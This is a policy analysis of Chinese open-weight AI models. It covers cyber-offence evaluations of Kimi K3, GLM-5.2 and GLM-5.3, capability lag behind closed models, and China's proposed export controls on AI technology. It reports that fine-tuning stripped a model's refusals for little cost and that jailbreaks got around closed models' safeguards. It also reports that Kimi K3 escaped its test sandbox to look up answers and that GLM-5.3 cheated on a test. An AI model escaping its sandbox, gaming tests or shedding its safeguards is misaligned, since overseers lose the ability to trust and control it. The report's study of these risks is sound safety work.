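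Chinese models may also carry political content. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and testers have found that DeepSeek's models evade questions about Tiananmen Square or repeat official language on Taiwan and Xinjiang. Kai-Fu Lee told Gardels that every culture censors something and that Western models have their own sensitivities about race and gender. That is true, but a Western developer being cautious is different from a state legally requiring developers to protect its reputation. Both sets of values are foreign to a user in Kenya, and having the weights at least makes it possible to change a model's values.

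Developers can train away a refusal once they notice it, but an omission that shows up only in answers to indirect questions is harder to find, especially without the training data, which model makers increasingly keep private. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models with disclosed training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. Such an omission could do real harm in a history lesson but very little in a program that sorts invoices.

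Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, sees wider influence as an advantage for China. In a June 2026 article with Xu Lei, which Cheung and Wang translate in part, Zhang argues that countries offered strong open models as a public good will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" and considers it more persuasive than exporting rules alone. The article is not government policy, but its argument is in tension with official descriptions of open source as help for poorer countries.

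Zhang's prediction could come true gradually. Programmers learn the tools that suit a model, companies build products on it, and officials write purchasing requirements around what is already installed. Replacing the model then means changing much of this too. Policy Circle describes a similar process, in which dependence comes from compatibility and accumulated technical choices rather than debt. It notes that technical standards can determine which systems a government certifies and whose equipment will connect to them.

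Experience so far suggests that open weights alone do little to lock users in. By Lambert and Brand's figures, Meta's models were the base for 44% of new derivatives in August 2024 and 11% in February 2026. Singapore switched from Meta's models to Alibaba's between consecutive versions of SEA-LION, and kept its own data and tests. The MIT licence doesn't require anyone to adopt Chinese rules on content or data. A government that also buys Chinese cloud services, chips and maintenance would find it much harder to switch, and those contracts are more likely than downloaded weights to bring in Chinese standards.

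Recipients still depend on China for future models, and TNW reports that Beijing has been considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models.

Few governments can avoid foreign AI. In a July 2026 brief, Stanford HAI advises them to manage their interdependence instead of aiming for full self-sufficiency. Policy Circle expects most countries to combine Chinese and American technology. It says governments should know where a model came from and how its developer trained it before using it in public administration, and should be able to run sensitive systems on national or trusted regional machines. It also calls for independent tests for political bias, security, data leaks and performance in local languages. Many poor countries lack the specialists to do all this alone, so they will have to rely partly on tests that others publish.

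## What safety tests of Chinese open-weight models show

Most published safety tests of Chinese open-weight models measure hacking ability, and the most authoritative one concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released the results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot published the weights, so critics and defenders of the release could cite official measurements of the model's abilities.

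### The Kimi K3 assessment

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave K3 two main tests. The first, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and contains 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. For each flaw, the model tries to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The model earns credit for 16 separate capabilities along the way, as TechInformed explains. The last and most serious is running any code the attacker chooses on the target.

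The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 computers. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 started with access to the network and had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

The institutes compared K3 with leading American closed models and with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exploit scores.

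| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Exploits that ran the attacker's own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 was clearly better than its open predecessor but clearly worse than the American models. It finished the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models had finished it six and seven times. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company network on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in. Reaching step 17 takes less than half the work, because TechInformed notes that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge.

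K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. This matters less than it sounds, because the model's weights were about to become public and users could have removed stronger safeguards anyway. But people who used K3 through Moonshot's own service, where the company could have blocked such requests, may also have met little resistance.

The assessment was preliminary and used few benchmarks. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests the institutes could run. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had deliberately left a path through it. K3 might do much worse against a real company with a competent security team.

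UK AISI and CAISI also tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to measure their full ability. The 76.2% therefore describes what the models could do, and ordinary customers could not have got that much help. In July, a criminal might have got more help from K3 than from a more capable American model that refused the request. The institutes did not test this, although it may be the more important comparison for misuse.

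The security company Irregular later tested K3 on its own machines. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on these scenarios. K3 had no confirmed success in harder tests, which required it to find flaws in real software.

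### How far behind the open models are

Scores like these are often easier to interpret as a capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the lag for hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

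AISI gave open and closed models the same 70 short tasks, found the closed model that performed most like each open one, and counted the months between their releases. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones for an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

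On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not the leading model even when it was new.

Reliability probably explains much of the difference in results between short and long tasks. If a model has to complete 32 steps in a row and has a 93% chance of success at each, it will finish about one attempt in ten. A model with a 99% chance at each step will finish about seven in ten. The two would look similar on single steps, but the second would seem far more dangerous in a full attack. This is only an illustration, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can sometimes retry one. Still, it happens to match the gap between K3 and the best closed models. Irregular similarly concluded from its own tests that K3's remaining weakness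 had more to do with staying reliable and efficient over long operations than with basic knowledge.

AISI is more cautious, since it could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it could not follow a long plan. It also treats the longer lag as weaker evidence, because it tested models on far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

AISI also warned that its estimate could not predict how soon open models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 provided some evidence in August. Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scored at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this does not prove that the lag has grown since the summer, but it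 does not support the idea that the lag is steadily shrinking towards zero either.

Most estimates of the lag in general ability are somewhat lower. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on how long a task models can handle. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can.

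*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December, gives the most recent estimate of how far open models trail closed ones. For each major open model, Raschka counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as well on a general index and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, but the gap had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so an American ban on Chinese models would set American users of open weights back by about three months.

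Results depend heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are. In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspected some of this in Moonshot's K3, though he co-founded Anthropic, a Moonshot competitor.

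The measured lag also depends on the start date. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. For Anthropic's Mythos-class models, the lag is two months shorter when measured from the public sale in June than from the announcement in April. The April date is the relevant one for defenders who had access from the beginning.

### Refusals and how long they last

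A safety test should measure both a model's abilities and whether it will use them for someone who plainly means harm. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* summarises an independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, that Yong and colleagues published in April 2026. They compared it with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 in areas including hacking, political censorship and requests related to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

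K2.5 had similar abilities to the two American models in areas with both peaceful and harmful uses, but it refused significantly fewer requests related to weapons. Yong and colleagues concluded that it might help malicious people make such weapons. K2.5 did have some safeguards, since it refused every request on a standard test of harmful prompts.

Yong and colleagues then tried to remove those refusals by training the model further. They estimated that an expert could do this in about ten hours with less than $500 of computing. The model's refusal rate on the standard test fell from 100% to 5%, and the model kept nearly all of its abilities. The altered model gave detailed help with violent crimes and weapons. They urged developers of open-weight models to conduct and publish more systematic safety evaluations.

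The result also shows the limits of such evaluations. Training K2.5 to refuse as often as Claude would have had some value, because careless or unskilled users would have met more refusals, but it would not have delayed a determined group with $500 for long. A safety report on an open-weight model therefore needs to describe what the model can do with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did before publishing gpt-oss.

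SaferAI, a nonprofit, found an even larger difference between GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Zhipu had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

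Never refusing is a poor record for a public service, but refusing constantly is also a problem. People who defend computer networks need help with many of the same tasks as criminals, and a model that cannot distinguish between the two is of little use to the defenders. Safeguards on closed models can also fail. FAR.AI, another nonprofit, found hundreds of ways to get around those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with prompts that worked for almost any request. The developers of closed models can at least fix such weaknesses for every user at once.

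Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, report that the simple techniques that usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards all failed against Claude models with their normal protections. The researchers chose the techniques themselves, so the result doesn't guarantee that Claude resists better ones.

Models can also misbehave when nobody asks them to. In August, K3 escaped from its isolated test environment and looked for the answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Irregular caught GLM-5.3 breaking its instructions during a test, which *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes as cheating. American closed models also cheat on tests.

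### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of training data

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 23 October 2026, worse at hacking, in addition to teaching it to refuse. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is K3 with a great deal of additional training, and the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily during that training.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general text and code used in the middle stage of training, and to a set of security tasks in the later stage, when the model learns by trial and error. The company removed both but kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then compared the resulting model with a version trained without these cuts, using an internal test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software.

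The version trained without the data cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the version that Moonshot released solved 81%. The released version was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, K3, which had solved 33.3%. The cuts removed only 9.5 of the 57 percentage points that the new training had added, about a sixth of the improvement, though they doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

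An American official accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggested that this could explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks, because Anthropic's safeguards block most answers about hacking and would have left K3 few to learn from. If so, the safeguards didn't hold Moonshot back for long. Three months later it had a far better hacking model, and Moonshot says most of the improvement remained after it removed the security material.

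Data removal should hold up better than refusal training once a model's weights are public. A model trained to refuse still has the underlying ability, and a little further training brings it out. If the model never learned something, a user has to teach it, which takes suitable data, some expertise and more computing. Data removal should work best for specialised knowledge that a model is unlikely to learn from the rest of its training data.

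Hacking is a poor candidate for removal because it is largely the skill of understanding how programs work and where they fail. A company can't remove that skill without making the model a worse programmer, and few customers would want that. This is probably why 81% was left. Users who hold the weights can also train the model on security material themselves, or give it the relevant documents while it works. The jump from K3 to K3.1 Pro shows how much additional training can add, though Moonshot used far more computing for it than most criminals could afford.

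Filtering can also fail to stop a model from picking up another model's habits. Nexairi Mentis describes an experiment in which Dang, Xie and Younis gave an AI agent a strong tendency to delete files, then trained a second agent on records of the first one's work. They included only safe, unrelated tasks and filtered out every word to do with deletion. The second agent still chose deletion in 100% of cases in the main test, compared with 5% for an agent whose teacher had no such tendency. The experiment tested the transfer of a habit, not of technical knowledge in documents, but it is a reason to test a filtered model rather than trust the filter.

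Moonshot tested K3.1 Pro for hacking ability and published a comparison with closed models, which few developers have done. The test showed that the model was good at hacking, and Moonshot released it knowing this. The company said that open weights should not extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is relevant to what China is contesting, because Moonshot accepts a limit on release and bases it on what closed models can already do. Nobody outside Moonshot can check the comparison, because the test is internal.

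### Marginal risk

Moonshot's reasoning depends on the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools allow. Suppose criminals would carry out 100 serious attacks in a year with the tools they have, and 103 if a developer published a new model. The marginal risk is three attacks. The other 100 are a good reason to improve security but not to withhold the model. The idea is sensible, because without it one could object to publishing a textbook. The difficulty is choosing what to compare the model with.

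In July, there was a strong case that K3 added little risk. GLM-5.2 was already available, and K3 scored only eight percentage points higher on ExploitBench. Neither model managed to run an attacker's own code on the target. Few criminals could have afforded the hardware to run K3, and those skilled enough to use the model well could presumably have done some damage without it. K3 did complete a full network attack in one of ten attempts, but no defenders were present.

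Defenders of K3.1 Pro can cite Moonshot's own figures. The released version scored just below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an open model that scored 85.7% on the same test, and the version without the cuts would have scored above it. If the figures are right, an attacker who already had V4.1-Flash gained little from K3.1 Pro, and a cut that looks small in isolation kept Moonshot from setting a new high for open models on this test.

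Publishing models also helps defenders, and this benefit should be weighed against the added risk. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend its systems when OpenAI's models tried to break into them in July. Moonshot argues that open models let small teams check old code that rarely gets a security review. Even Fasano and colleagues, who severely criticise Zhipu's safeguards, accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit defenders.

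The opposing argument is that small increases in risk add up over successive releases. If each developer compares its model only with the last open one, each can truthfully say that it added little. In the example above, ten releases that each add three attacks lead to 130 attacks a year, without any developer appearing reckless. Test scores have risen in a similar way, but faster. Moonshot's published models went from 33.3% to 81% on the company's own test in just over three months. Moonshot's principle of staying behind closed models has a similar weakness, because it allows open weights to reach any level of danger as long as a closed model got there first.

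A comparison with closed models also leaves out their safeguards. An open model with the same abilities lacks those protections, so it may add a large risk even if closed models had those abilities months earlier. The jailbreaks that FAR.AI found reduce this difference for some closed models but don't eliminate it.

AISI calculates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro was the weakest of the four models, but an attacker could have made about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

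GLM-5.3 can also be dangerous outside a simulation. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied the interval between the publication of a software fix and its arrival on users' computers. For about $1,000 of computing, GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser that people were still running. Skilled attackers have long known about this interval, but the model lets less skilled people with a modest budget exploit it. This is a marginal risk, meaning one added to the risk that already existed.

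It is unclear whether defenders gain as much as attackers. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. The lag between closed and open models helps defenders, since those with early access to a closed model can repair software before open models catch up. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws with Mythos Preview by the time GLM-5.3 appeared. But users remain exposed until someone fixes the flaws and they install the fixes.

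Based on these numbers, publishing K3 probably added little to the risk of cyberattacks, while publishing GLM-5.3 added more. The effect of K3.1 Pro is harder to judge. Publishing it added little risk if V4.1-Flash is as capable as Moonshot's test suggests, but together the two models made open-weight models much more capable within a few months.

The evidence on biological and chemical weapons is much more limited. Refusal counts measure how often a model agrees to help, but not whether a novice could succeed with its help. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If K2.5 is about as capable as American models from the end of that year, as Yong and colleagues found, the same doubt applies to it, and its safeguards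 can be removed within a day. A lag of a few months also helps less here. Software companies can use the time to fix flaws, but a health ministry would need much longer to develop vaccines and train hospital staff.

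## China's own rules and proposals for limiting release

Chinese regulation covers AI services much more closely than it covers the publication of model weights. Webster calls China's rules for generative AI services hosted in the country unusually well developed, especially on censorship and monitoring. But someone in Brazil who downloads a Chinese model and runs it at home is not using a service hosted in China. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, included AI legislation in its 2025 and 2026 work plans, but no official draft has appeared, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. Proposals for limiting release have come instead from legal scholars and, since October 2026, from the ministries that control technology exports.

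### What Chinese scholars propose

Several prominent legal scholars want the state to regulate open models by grade, an approach called tiered governance. Cheung and Wang name Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law, and Zhang Huibin, who also hopes that open models will spread Chinese rules abroad. Zhou Hui wrote about the legal governance of open-source models in 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 made them famous, so the idea is not just a reaction to their success. He also led the group that drafted a Model Law on Artificial Intelligence, which is independent academic research that neither the legislature nor the cabinet requested.

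Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a tiered scheme in May 2026 at a roundtable convened by the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court. For basic and general-purpose open-source technology, developers would only have to file with a regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Developers would in principle not publish core technology that bears on national security, or would open it only in a limited way within a strictly controlled scope.

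Gu Lingyun of Peking University told the same roundtable that developers and regulators cannot track a model's files once people have modified and shared them. Gu also called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty", because an organisation that holds the weights does not depend on a foreign provider. Chen's tiers are one way to keep that benefit for most models while controlling the few that worry the state.

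Huang Li goes further and wants the government to write a negative list of models that nobody may open-source. Huang would bar developers from publishing weights that could help someone find vulnerabilities in computer systems or work out how to synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons. A major project of the National Social Science Fund supported the research, which gives the proposal some standing but doesn't make it government policy.

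Huang and Chen would withhold models for different reasons. Huang's list depends on what a model can help people do, much like the capability thresholds in Western safety frameworks. Chen's top tier depends on whether a technology bears on national security, which could cover a model that is valuable to China but not dangerous to anyone. An American official could defend withholding a model on the same grounds.

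Huang's proposal also needs a threshold. Almost any model that programs well can find some vulnerabilities, so a literal reading would bar the open release of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and probably most useful coding models. The state would have to decide how many vulnerabilities a model may find, how serious they may be, and how much help it may give before its developer must withhold the weights. The weapons half of the list needs a similar threshold, since even a chemistry textbook gives a little help with making weapons.

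The idea of tiers had spread beyond law journals by late July, when the CCTV-linked account Yuyuan Tantian explained the reasoning behind it to a general audience. In August, Cheung and Wang still described it as a discussion among scholars and in the Party's mouthpieces.

Cheung and Wang cite a Reuters report of 7 July that the commerce ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials at the meetings also suggested using the National Security Law to punish people who leak or steal AI technology. Ten days after the report, Xi urged countries to encourage open source. His appeal is compatible with the talks if officials were mainly worried about leaks and theft, but the government was apparently already considering limits when he spoke.

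### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry issued Announcement No. 48, which contains both a proposal and an order. The ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three concern AI, including large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. The draft would ban the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and require licences for the other 26. The public had until 15 November to comment, and the new entries are not binding until the ministries formally revise the catalogue and put it into effect.

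The order took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue is in force, anyone who wants to export a technology on the draft list must first register on the ministry's website, even if the export is already under way. The duty applies when a company:

- transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad, for example by selling a patent;
- licenses technology from China for use abroad;
- comes under foreign ownership or control while it owns the technology;
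- does anything else for which the ministry specifically demands registration.

On the form, companies identify the exporter, the recipient and the destination country, and state the technology's purpose and value. A ministry spokesperson said in published answers to journalists that companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The announcement sets out no procedure for refusing a registration. Registering is therefore much less demanding than getting a licence, but the ministry still learns who plans to export what, and an official who dislikes a plan can presumably discourage it in other ways.

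### When a large model counts as restricted

The draft contains three alternative tests for large models. Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, reports that a model's core technology is restricted if the model meets any one of them:

1. its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations;
2. it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
3. its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

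The compute threshold is the same as the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration dropped, and ten times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. Rong applied the tests to four Chinese models.

| Model | Test it meets | Are the weights public? | Result under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Parameters (2.8 trillion) | Yes | Exempt |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.8 Max | Parameters (2.4 trillion) | Yes | Published version exempt |
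| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | Top-ten ranking (1.6 trillion parameters) | Yes | Exempt |
| Baidu, ERNIE 5.0 | Parameters (over 2 trillion) | No | Restricted |

The exemptions come from a sentence in the announcement that excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. Rong reads this as covering Kimi K3, although K3's licence restricts commercial hosts and Moonshot does not call the model open source. Rong is probably right, because Chinese policy texts use "open source" loosely and the ministry could hardly recall files that people worldwide have saved.

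K3 clearly passes the parameter test but probably falls short of the compute test. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. For each token, an active parameter takes part in about two calculations when the model processes the token and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust that parameter. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so training it takes about 6.2 × 10¹¹ calculations per token. Moonshot would have had to train K3 on roughly 160 trillion tokens to reach the limit of 10²⁶ calculations. It trained the earlier Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion. If K3 had needed 40 trillion, training would have taken about 2.5 × 10²⁵ calculations, a quarter of the limit. Learning by trial and error in the later stages adds computing that this formula does not fully capture.

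The two results differ because K3 uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. A model of the same size that used all of them would reach 10²⁶ calculations after training on only about 6 trillion tokens. The drafters' parameter test can therefore restrict very large Chinese models that would escape a rule based only on compute.

None of the three tests measures danger directly. Size is a poor guide, since a small recent model can outperform a much larger older one. The ranking test tracks ability more closely, but it is relative. A model in eleventh place next year could be far better at hacking than this year's leader and still fail to qualify. Rankings also differ between benchmarks, so which models qualify depends heavily on the benchmarks the ministries use.

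According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026), the draft would also ban the export of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. Both are legal categories for information the state considers sensitive, and core data is the more sensitive. The export ban would also cover high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

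The entries on hacking come closest to a safety threshold. The ministry's spokesperson said the proposed bans include technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and the proposed restrictions include AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. Huang wanted to stop developers from publishing models that can find vulnerabilities, whereas the ministries would let companies export vulnerability-discovery technology with a licence. It is unclear whether a general-purpose model with strong hacking skills, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, would count as such technology. Neither the announcement nor the spokesperson's answers mention models that could help with biological or chemical weapons. The draft would ban exports of certain pathogen technology, but it lists that technology under biomedicine.

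### Why publishing is easier than a private sale

The ministry treats a restricted model differently depending on how it reaches people abroad. The spokesperson said the core question is whether restricted technology leaves China.

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website, an API or other online software | Outside the controls |
| As a light version that runs on their own devices | Outside the controls |
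| By downloading weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Through a new open-source release | Automatic licence |
| On the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Through other local deployment abroad | Ordinary licence |

An automatic licence is meant to usually let companies export as soon as they file. The spokesperson presented this as support for an open-source ecosystem, and offered the same treatment for joint research abroad and for Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres overseas. The licence can help only with restricted technology, because companies may not export banned technology.

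Under the Chinese draft, a foreign customer could keep using a restricted model through its developer's service, since the technology would not leave China. The American order of June 2026, by contrast, cut foreigners off from models that stayed on Anthropic's servers. The Chinese approach is less disruptive for customers and suits Chinese companies that sell access.

The leniency towards open source is odder. Suppose Alibaba wanted to install Qwen4-Max, whose weights it has not published, on the computers of a bank in Riyadh. If the model is restricted, Alibaba would need an ordinary licence, and an official could ask who works at the bank and how it protects its machines. But Alibaba would qualify for an automatic licence if it published the same weights for everyone, including that bank and any criminal with enough hardware. A rule designed mainly to keep dangerous models away from dangerous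 people, or to keep Chinese know-how at home, would be stricter about publishing the weights than about installing them at one bank.

One possible explanation is that the ministries wanted to control private transfers without giving up the commercial and diplomatic benefits of open models. Chen's scheme would have been stricter, requiring a security assessment before anyone published frontier technology, while the ministries propose a licence that companies should normally get on request. But the spokesperson said the draft's easier terms reflect "graded and classified" management, so some of the scholars' language has reached an official proposal.

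The ministry also promised "more convenience and support" for exports that WAICO members need for capacity-building, technology sharing and joint rule-making. This may help poorer members, but it also makes access depend partly on WAICO membership. Chinese commentators object when the United States reserves technology for its friends, and the same objection would apply if a poor country outside WAICO had to wait longer for a model.

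### The first registrations

DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week. Late on 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian announced that both had obtained rights to open-source and license their technology overseas. The account in Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) argues that the catalogue is meant to draw boundaries rather than simply restrict exports, and that the ministry explained in more detail what it would leave alone than what it would control. The next day, MiniMax confirmed its registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange (Yicai, 2026). The registration covers several models that the company had recently released or expected to release.

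MiniMax said that open-sourcing required the registration. This settles whether the announcement covers publishing weights, which its four situations do not explicitly include. But the form suits such a release poorly because it calls for the recipient and the destination country, and a developer publishing weights cannot know either. The registration of several models together, some not yet released, also suggests that the ministry was recording plans rather than testing each model for danger.

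The process seems to have reassured some businesses. In Cailian Press's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (财联社, 2026), the founder of a start-up that sells abroad said that smaller companies used to guess where the legal limits lay and often held back overseas to be safe. An analyst at a large brokerage said in the same article that foreign customers had worried about compliance and would now trust Chinese models more. Both have an interest in seeing Chinese AI sell, but a clear procedure is plausibly better for exporters than an unwritten one.

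Chinese companies have kept publishing since the announcement on 16 October. DeepSeek open-sourced DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models, on 20 October, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Like K3, the new model is far above the parameter limit, and it is much better than K3 at hacking. If Moonshot complied with the order, it registered the model and nobody blocked the release.

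Other companies were more cautious in November. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without weights, and Zhipu promised to publish GLM-5.4 only after strengthening its safeguards. Alibaba had withheld flagship models long before the commerce ministry's meetings, and Zhipu gave its own safety reason, as it had for GLM-5.3 in August. The fact that both companies attended the meetings is therefore only weak evidence of official pressure. The releases show that registration has not stopped companies from openly releasing very capable models, but they don't show whether officials privately discouraged particular companies.

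### Safety, leakage or leverage

The ministry gives safety as a reason for the AI entries. Its spokesperson warned that people could use AI-driven malicious code against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that such technology could endanger humanity's common security if non-state actors or malicious organisations obtained it. The spokesperson also said the government wanted to keep AI under human control. Much of this resembles the reasons a Western laboratory might give for its own thresholds. The explanation fits the proposed ban on malicious-code technology well, but the tests based on size and ranking less so.

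Concern about losing know-how explains more of the draft. Rong traces this concern partly to Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, the American company Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus abandoned the deal in August. The registration order covers cases like this, in which a foreign company gains control of the owner of Chinese technology.

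The draft also covers the design of advanced chips and the technology for running clusters of 10,000 or more accelerators. Both help rivals build AI but are of little use to criminals who want to misuse it. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say that China once relied on imported technology but now exports it too, so it needs to keep core technologies from leaving the country. The solar entries, which set limits for polysilicon production, reflect the same reasoning and have little to do with runaway AI.

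The controls could also give China leverage in its dispute with the United States. Rong describes the list as a bargaining chip in international negotiations on AI governance. Washington and Beijing had recently agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and to begin talks on AI. In China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), the trade specialist Wendy Cutler says the announcement shows how fragile that truce is and warns of American retaliation. The ministry denies targeting any country and calls the revision routine.

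A flexible licensing system is useful in a negotiation because officials can tighten or relax it without passing a new law, but it gives them leverage only if it controls something the other side needs. American companies already have stronger models than China's, and anyone can download the best open Chinese models without Beijing's help. The solar entries therefore probably offer more leverage than those on large models. For the AI entries, preventing leakage is the best-supported motive, though safety is also a real motive for some.

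### What might make Beijing stop a release

In August, before the export proposal, Webster doubted some observers' prediction that the Communist Party will restrict open models once dissidents can use them to get around censorship. He thinks officials are confident that they control China's internet well enough. Dissidents would still need somewhere to post what a model wrote, and the large platforms require people in China to verify their identity. Developers also build some political restrictions into the weights, and anyone who tried to reach a mass audience would probably leave traces.

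Webster finds a reaction to cyberattacks much more plausible. An open model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos could put important Chinese systems at risk, or criminals could use it in an attack elsewhere that damaged China's reputation. He compares the blame that could follow to the recriminations against China over Covid. But he points out that China is already vulnerable to American spies, who have better models of their own. A new release increases the danger only if it helps someone who has the motive, skill and computing power to attack China but has lacked a good enough model.

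Webster's argument has held up fairly well. The government has since allowed the release of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, each much better at hacking than its predecessor. But the condition about skill may be weakening, because GLM-5.3 lets less skilled people turn published software fixes into attacks.

A demonstration that a model could help create a dangerous pathogen might also change officials' minds. They could ban the release of the most advanced models, but Webster notes that they could instead require developers to remove dangerous knowledge from training data or train models to refuse dangerous requests. Refusals offer little protection once users can modify a model, so relying on them would be riskier than relying on filtered data.

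Several Chinese experts told Webster that American companies, being ahead, would probably encounter any extraordinary danger first. Beijing could then stop the next Chinese release in time, or learn which safeguards to require. The lag gives officials a few months' warning, but the warning may be incomplete because a closed model with good safeguards might cause little visible harm. Nobody would then find out what criminals could do with the same abilities until an open model had them, and by that time its weights could not be recalled.

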